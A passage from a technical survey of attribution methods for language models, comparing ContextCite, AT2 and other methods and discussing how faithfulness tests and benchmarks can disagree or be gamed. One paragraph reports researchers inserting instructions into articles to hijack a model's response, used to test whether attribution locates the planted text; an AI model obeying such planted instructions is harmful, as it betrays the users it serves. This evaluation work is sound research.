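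$$\min_{s,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - \sum_i s_i\, v_i^{(j)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|$$

Like a sum, the logarithm of $p_j/(1-p_j)$ can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The last term penalises large scores and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without it, the problem would have infinitely many solutions whenever there are more sentences than removals. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, for example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences using 32 removals. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each separately.

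So few removals can be enough because a response usually depends on few sentences. In theory, the number of removals required grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The method is close to LIME, except that it doesn't favour perturbations near the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the weighting that SHAP uses and found that the sentences it identified were less influential, especially with few removals.

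ContextCite was tested on news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) and on questions about Wikipedia text (TyDi QA and HotpotQA), with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-3-mini. The comparison methods were leave-one-out, average attention, gradient length and the similarity in meaning between a source sentence and a response sentence. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all of these on both measures. Attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi. In a smaller test on summaries and HotpotQA, ContextCite also did best with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

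The researchers estimate that 32 removals take 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every sentence of the response. Leave-one-out would need 166 runs for the average TyDi QA article but only about 32 for the average news article, so ContextCite saves little compute on short texts.

Single words are harder to score than sentences. On DROP, whose questions require reasoning about a paragraph, word-level ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a response depends on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

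### AT2: learning which attention heads to use

ContextCite has to start again for every response. *Attribution with Attention*, or AT2, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduced in April 2025, learns from removals once and then needs none for new examples. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ of layer $\ell$ and scores part $i$ of the source by

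$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,\,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head pays to that part, averaged over the output tokens. Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.30 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.55. Averaging the heads ranks the second sentence first (0.30 against 0.20). If the coefficients are 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the first sentence leads by 0.31 to 0.105.

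Training starts with equal coefficients, equivalent to averaging, and adjusts them so that the totals correlate with the measured effects of removals. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 removals per response would use as many passes to explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation only for someone who explains more than 2,000 responses from the same model. After training, scoring a Llama response on HotpotQA took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

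The evaluation covered three kinds of task, with 400 examples from each dataset:

| Task | Datasets | Models | General training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3.5-mini | Dolly 15k, mixed instructions |
| Question answering | HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | the same two | Dolly 15k |
| Intermediate reasoning | DROP, Global Opinions QA | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen (7 billion) | AGIEval, reasoning problems |

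In the third task, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The explanation scores how much the sentences or tokens of that reasoning, and any passage in the prompt, influence the final response. The alternative methods were average attention, gradient length and ContextCite's procedure with 32 to 256 removals.

For both source texts and intermediate reasoning, AT2 had a higher LDS and a larger top-5 drop than average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many removals. The main results for the first two tasks are averages over one summarisation dataset and three question-answering datasets, so they mostly reflect question answering. AT2 did about as well when trained on general data as when trained on examples from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

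AT2 and average attention use the same attention weights, so the gap between them comes only from the coefficients. For Phi-3.5-mini, averaging did quite badly but AT2 did well. The attention weights therefore contain information about the effects of removals, but averaging mixes the useful heads with many others. For a football question about field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 attended to exactly these numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated text. The useful heads also differ between models. Phi's largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while those of the other two models were spread over the whole network.

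This doesn't show that raw attention works as an explanation, because nobody would know which heads to use without the removals. The coefficients also can't show why the model wrote one word instead of another, because the attention weights are the same for every candidate word.

### An advantage for methods fitted to removals

ContextCite is trained on the same kind of removal that the LDS uses as a test. The test removals are new, so it can't memorise the answers, but it still has an advantage over attention and gradients, which aren't trained on this task. AT2 has a similar advantage, although it is trained on other examples.

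Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite again in July 2026, together with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out at lower cost, TracLLM combines a search through long texts with scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley combines Shapley values with a search for similar internal representations. These are the results for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters:

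| Method | TyDi QA, LDS | HotpotQA, LDS | Summaries, LDS | TyDi QA, top-1 drop | HotpotQA, top-1 drop | Summaries, top-1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| AttriBoT | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 104.9 |
| TracLLM | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| TokenShapley | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 49.8 | 3.5 | 13.0 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS in each column, and AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drop. Each method ranks first on the measure closest to its own procedure. On summaries, AttriBoT's top-1 drop is twice ContextCite's, but its LDS is lower. Trinh and colleagues conclude that each measure gives higher scores to methods that share its assumptions.

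With Llama 3, ContextCite also had the largest top-1 drop on all three datasets. It isn't fitted to single removals, so being tested on the kind of removal it is fitted to doesn't fully explain its results. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, so AttriBoT's approximation of it may have been poor for Llama 3.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on planted causes. They inserted instructions into articles to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the inserted text first in more than 95% of cases. Two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 cases. In one apparent failure, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death. Phi had refused to summarise the article, and it also refused without the inserted text, so that sentence was probably the real cause of the refusal.

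But Trinh and colleagues' test of answers is less favourable to ContextCite. It measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the accuracy of the answers instead of their probability. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons, although ContextCite beat it on the LDS for every model and dataset in the main results. The answer test used different questions, so the change of measure may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

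A high LDS is evidence only that the scores predict the effects of removals like those in the test. In a HotpotQA prompt with 42 sentences, a typical removal takes out about 21, which is quite different from deleting just one. An evaluator who cares about small changes could fit ContextCite as usual and then calculate the LDS on removals of only two or three sentences.

### Facts stated twice and facts needed together

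Adding up scores assumes that each sentence has the same effect whatever else is present. Suppose a text states twice that a factory closed in March, and the log-probability of a summary is −1 with at least one of the two sentences and −5 without both. In another text, the summary needs two different facts, so its log-probability is −1 only if both sentences are present. The table gives the best linear prediction for each, when all four combinations are equally common and there is no penalty on the scores:

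| Sentences kept | Stated twice, measured | Stated twice, predicted | Both needed, measured | Both needed, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Only the first | −1 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Only the second | −1 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Neither | −5 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Each sentence gets a score of 2 in both texts, so the scores alone don't show whether one sentence would be enough or both are essential. The LDS looks good at 0.82 in both cases, but the model wrongly predicts a fall of 2 when a single sentence is removed. The real fall is 0 in the first text and 4 in the second. Leave-one-out scores differ between the texts, with 0 for each duplicate and 4 for each sentence in the pair, but the zeros would suggest that the closure had no influence on the summary.

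More copies make the problem worse. If a text states a fact ten times, a random removal of half the sentences takes out every copy only once in 1,024 attempts. With 32 removals, there is a 97% chance that none takes out every copy, which leaves ContextCite with no evidence that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back some removals to check the LDS of each explanation, but those removals would almost certainly not reveal the effect either.

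Repetition is common in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. Models also repeat themselves when they reason. In one of AT2's examples, the final response says that religious freedom fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability", a phrase that appears twice in the preceding reasoning. HotpotQA has the opposite problem, since its questions require information from more than one document. This may be why ContextCite's LDS is lower there than on TyDi QA.

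Sentences can also interact through grammar. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John, which changes one fact as well as deleting another. Attribution can also miss influence that passes through generated tokens, so a sentence that follows from an earlier part of the response may get no source.

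One remedy is to score combinations of inputs too. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) do this in *SPEX* for texts with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods could handle only about 20. They assume that few combinations matter, so they can search for the important ones without trying them all. On long inputs, their method reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than methods that score only individual parts. For the duplicates above, a score of 4 for each sentence and −4 for the pair would reproduce all four results. For the two facts needed together, the scores would be 0 for each fact and 4 for the pair.

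*MaxShapley* (2025) instead handles overlap by splitting an answer into key points, rating how well each document supports each point, and counting only the best available support. Two identical documents then share the credit equally. However, the ratings measure how well the documents support the answer, so they can't show which document the model used.

Better estimates of single removals don't solve the problem either, because even perfectly accurate leave-one-out effects would be zero for two duplicates. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate all leave-one-out effects with a number of model runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Its guarantee requires the effects of complex interactions to shrink quickly.

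The model can also hold a passage's information in its memory, where it remains after the passage is removed from the prompt. Trinh and colleagues trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from another. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after training. Average agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings, and the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after training.

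Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even when the model also knows the fact. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support. But a lower score may be correct if the aim is to measure the effect of removing the passage, since the trained model can often answer without it.

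## Comparing methods across tasks and tests

Choosing one attribution method for several tasks requires comparing methods on all of them, and the rankings often change between tasks and tests. Some of these changes are real, while others come from how the evaluator ran the comparison. To tell them apart, the evaluator should use the same model, explain the same score and use the same unit throughout, include random attribution scores as a baseline, and report each task separately with an estimate of uncertainty. Every task needs at least one faithfulness test, plus a comparison with human references where they exist.

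### Holding the model, the score and the unit fixed

The result of a removal test depends on the model as well as the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this for the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the model's output $f$ as the evaluator removes one word, then two, and so on up to all $N$:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R_k})\big]$$

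Suppose two models each add up the weights of the words present. Model A gives four words weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B gives them 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In both cases, the weights are a perfect explanation. Removing A's words in order of weight, from largest to smallest, cumulatively lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For B, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. B's explanation scores higher only because B relies mostly on one word.

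Real classifiers differ even more. On the same dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare models this way, including the one by Chrysostomou and Aletras on unfamiliar domains. They propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce:

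$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

AOPC can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for model A and from 0.35 to 0.90 for model B, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for A but only 0.64 for B when rescaled to each model's range. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the words, or about 479 million orders for twelve words, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising ones.

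Two methods that explain the same model and text have the same AOPC limits, so rescaling can't change which one scores higher on that text. But the limits vary between texts, so if integrated gradients has an AOPC of 0.5 on question answering and 0.3 on summarisation, that doesn't show that it explains answers better than summaries.

Changing the unit of text being scored can also have a large effect on results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures how well the effects of deleting text from one model's input match the effects for another model. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. An evaluator who scores words in translations and sentences in summaries could easily mistake a difference between units for a difference between tasks. Scoring individual words may take too much computation for long documents, but the evaluator can still score both words and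 sentences on a task with shorter texts.

### Controls that ought to do badly

A test by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, shows what a missing random baseline can hide. They mask the top-ranked 10% of a text's tokens and ask an editor, a second language model, to fill the gaps so that the classifier changes its answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A good explanation should need less masking. These are the average percentages for a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and one of the editors, on film reviews (SST2 and IMDb) and news topics (AG-News):

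| Scores | SST2 | IMDb | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (sum of absolute values) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Prediction difference | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient · embedding | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random baseline | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

KernelSHAP (a sampled version of SHAP) and integrated gradients do no better than the random scores in the last row. Without that row, they would look somewhat worse than the other methods but still useful. On AG-News, no method beats random scores by more than two points, so the test can hardly distinguish between methods there.

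The poor result for integrated gradients, which did well in the translation and summary tests, may have a technical cause. All the explanations contrasted two labels. For gradient length, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtracted one label's gradients from the other's, but for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP they subtracted the finished maps. They also used only five steps to compute integrated gradients.

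Comparing methods with random scores doesn't reveal every problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested several gradient methods on text continuation and translation, measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. Two of the methods, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, use no information about which token they are supposed to explain, yet in most settings they matched or beat the methods that do, including integrated gradients.

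The paper presents this as an advantage when the right next token is unknown. It also suggests that the test mostly rewards finding words that matter for any prediction. An evaluator can check this by swapping maps within a sentence. If the map for "baan" does as well as the map for "zijn" when the test measures the probability of "zijn", the test isn't measuring whether the explanation is specific to that word.

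*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses another control, in which the data give the model no reason to associate particular words or positions with a label. An explanation method that still consistently favours certain words or positions should therefore do badly on faithfulness tests. This control could expose a bias towards early tokens, like the one Jin and colleagues found in attention flow.

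### Separate tasks, repeated runs and paired intervals

An average over tasks can hide nearly everything about a method. These are some of the comprehensiveness results that Huang and Chan published for Llama in January:

| Scores | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | TellMeWhy | WikiBio | Average | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.271 | 0.136 | 0.330 | 0.398 | 2.396 | 0.706 | 0.800 |
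| Random baseline | 0.422 | 0.318 | 2.381 | 0.796 | 1.475 | 1.078 | 0.753 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.430 | 0.304 | 2.462 | 1.322 | 1.059 | 1.115 | 0.779 |

Of nine methods, value zeroing came last on four datasets and first on WikiBio. It ranks eighth by average score, but would rank first without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The datasets with the largest scores determine the ranking. Averaging each method's ranks instead of its scores would avoid this and give value zeroing an average rank of 7.4.

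Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) set a useful standard in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* They study automatic scorers that judge whether sources support an answer, rather than token influence, but the statistical problem is the same. A scorer "transfers" only if it stays within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset. None of the eight scorers met this standard on the datasets of generated answers labelled by people. The scorers' rankings on two of the datasets had a Kendall correlation of −0.64, which, with no ties, means that 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers swapped places.

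Confidence intervals should be paired, meaning that the evaluator calculates the difference between two methods on each text before averaging. Suppose the comprehensiveness of two methods on five texts is:

| Method | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

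The 95% interval for each average extends about 0.39 either side, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. The interval for the difference runs only from 0.031 to 0.049, because A is slightly better on every text. The intervals should treat each text as one observation, since tokens from the same text aren't independent.

Such intervals matter most when samples are small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies four faithfulness tests to six models, but uses only seven prompts. If two methods were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that one of them would win on at least six of the seven prompts. Testing six models on the same prompts doesn't make the prompts more representative.

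The evaluator should also repeat the random parts of the test, including the random baseline, the masks and any sampled output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that changing the decoding settings altered the results of every established method by more than 2% and HETA's own by less than 1%. A 2% change could reverse the ranking of two methods with close scores, though it hardly matters when one scores twice as high as the other.

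### Do classification results carry over to generation?

Much of the evidence about attribution methods comes from classifiers, so it matters whether the same methods do well on generated text. The study by Huang and Chan covers both. The first of their two main sets of results is for Llama, and in January it ranked the nine methods on sufficiency as follows:

| Scores | IMDb (classification) | TellMeWhy (generation) | WikiBio (generation) |
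|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random baseline | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Attention, last layer | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Saliency | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value zeroing | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Input × gradient | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 8.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

The squared differences between the method rankings for IMDb and TellMeWhy add up to 120, so their Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 120)/(9 × 80) = 0. The correlation is 0.16 between the two generation datasets, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and 0.66 between IMDb and WikiBio. These results don't suggest that generation tasks share a ranking of their own.

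The revised results, in which ReAGent replaces layer gradient × activation, look completely different. These are the correlations for both versions and all the models:

| Results | IMDb and TellMeWhy | TellMeWhy and WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, January | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Llama (8 billion parameters), revised | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, January | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Mistral, revised | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Llama (70 billion parameters), revised | −0.33 | 0.79 |

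In the second row, rankings carry over from one generation task to another but not from classification to generation. Four of the five rows lean this way, which is a good reason not to choose a method for summaries just because it did well on film reviews. But the revised Mistral results lean the other way, and the results for both Mistral and the smaller Llama changed considerably between versions.

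Three datasets can't settle the question, because IMDb differs from the other two in more than the type of output. BoolQ is also a classification task, but for the smaller Llama in the revision, the ranking on BoolQ correlated at 0.75 with TellMeWhy, 0.85 with WikiBio and only 0.08 with IMDb. The important difference may therefore be between judging sentiment and using facts from a passage.

The correlations are also uncertain because they compare only nine methods. If two rankings of nine methods were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8} = 0.35$, so values such as 0.20 and 0.35 are compatible with no relationship. Several of the methods are similar and tend to move up or down the rankings together, which adds to the uncertainty. A better experiment would use the same texts for both kinds of task. For example, the model could label a review as positive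 or negative and then summarise it, so that only the output changes.

### Tests that disagree and tests that people can game

Recent studies confirm that the choice of test can change which method ranks first. Trinh and colleagues found in July 2026 that the log-probability drop and the LDS ranked methods similarly overall, but that their own measure, APS, changed the order, especially for the two Qwen models. APS also measures whether attributions stay consistent when the model has already learned the facts.

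Even the number of passages removed can change how methods rank. For Llama 3 on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, AttriBoT had the largest drop when the test removed only the top passage (49.9, against 47.5 for ContextCite and 46.0 for TracLLM). It had the smallest drop when the test removed the top five (96.3, against 103.0 for ContextCite and 100.5 for TracLLM).

The results for ReAGent differ more between studies. In the HETA study, which uses the soft test without the correction for the share of words kept, ReAGent consistently came second to HETA. In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test with saved attention weights, it came eighth of nine on average for both Llama and Mistral, ahead of only the random baseline. In their deletion test with Mistral, it did slightly worse than random scores (0.233 against 0.238). The correction may not be the only reason for the difference, because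 Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings and the two studies compared it with different methods.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that helps explain such conflicts. An explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a family of changes to the input, and a tolerance for error. It has to predict the effects of those changes, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. Two tests that change the input differently can therefore give different results without either being wrong. Most language models never train on texts full of gaps, so the usual removal tests don't meet the training requirement.

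Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original SST2 sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, deleting the top-ranked tokens made 20% to 81% of the texts unusual, depending on the attribution method. Replacing those tokens with a mask token made 93% to 99% unusual, while replacing them with text from the editors made only 1% to 11% unusual. For the Gemma model fine-tuned on the task, fewer than 3% of texts were unusual with every kind of replacement. The same removal test can therefore be reasonable for one model and unreliable for another.

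Natural text still leaves some doubt about their own test, because an editor that knows the target label may add strong new words.

Explanation benchmarks can also be gamed deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this by exploiting how easy it is to recognise texts with missing words. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts, texts with only the top-ranked words, and texts without those words. Their wrapper passes original texts to the unchanged classifier, but sets the confidence in the original label to zero when it detects that the top-ranked words are missing.

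On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. With it, random explanations had a combined sufficiency and comprehensiveness score of 0.77 out of 1. The best score without it was 0.37, from LIME. The models tested were BERT classifiers. The exploit needs a separate detector for each attribution method, so it wouldn't work in a comparison where every method explains the same unmodified model.

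A second exploit is harder to rule out. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator model on randomly masked texts, then tests whether it can predict the right label from an explanation's words. Hsia and colleagues picked the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass. The words worked as a code for the label, and the proxy test for translation has the same weakness.

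### The conflicting verdicts on attention

Attention has had the most contradictory results of any method. It did worse than gradient length in the 2020 proxy test, but in the 2026 student test it was among the best and far ahead of the gradient methods. Differences in the model, the layer, the way of combining heads or the test could each explain the reversal.

Huang and Chan's revision helps to separate some of these factors because it always uses the last layer. The table gives attention's rank among nine methods. Deletion removes words in order of their scores, and insertion adds them back to an empty text. The last column is sufficiency with saved attention weights:

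| Model | Dataset | Deletion | Insertion | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | IMDb | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama | SST2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama | BoolQ | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral | IMDb | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral | SST2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral | BoolQ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With Llama, the three tests give largely similar rankings, but the rankings vary by task. Attention is among the best methods for sentiment and among the worst for yes-or-no questions. With Mistral, the rankings also depend on the test. On IMDb, attention comes first in two tests and sixth in the third. Model size may also affect the rankings. When the model recomputed its attention for each masked text, attention's average sufficiency ranked sixth of nine methods for the smaller Llama but first of eight for the one with 70 billion parameters.

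The choice of layer can matter just as much. In the alignment tests by Xintong Li and colleagues, attention did far worse in the last layer than in the middle ones, so testing only the last layer would have led them to reject attention outright. The method of combining heads has a similar effect. AT2 produced a much better explanation from the same attention weights than a plain average did.

Some tests also ask for information that attention doesn't provide. *Surrogate Fidelity* splits the effect of deleting a piece of text into a size and a direction:

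$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the model's internal vector and $v$ is the direction that raises the explained score $\ell$. If two deletions change the vector by the same amount, but the cosine between $\Delta z$ and $v$ is 0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other, their effects on $\ell$ are opposite. Attention weights are never negative, and *Surrogate Fidelity* finds them uninformative about these signed effects. Attention is therefore at a greater disadvantage in tests that depend on whether a word supports or opposes the output than in tests that measure only the size of a change.

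None of this settles the conflict between the two translation studies, because nearly everything differed between them. Jierui Li and colleagues used transformers with only two layers for their small datasets, and they used attention scores to select prefix words as well as source words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used much larger models, and their maps contain only source scores. The proxy received a few selected words, while the student received the whole map, which reveals part of the translation.

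Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that attention maps were the easiest for their Attributor to reproduce, which may have helped attention in the student test. Running Marian's maps through both tests would check this directly. If attention then beat gradient length in the student test but lost to it in the proxy test, the model and the layer couldn't explain the difference.
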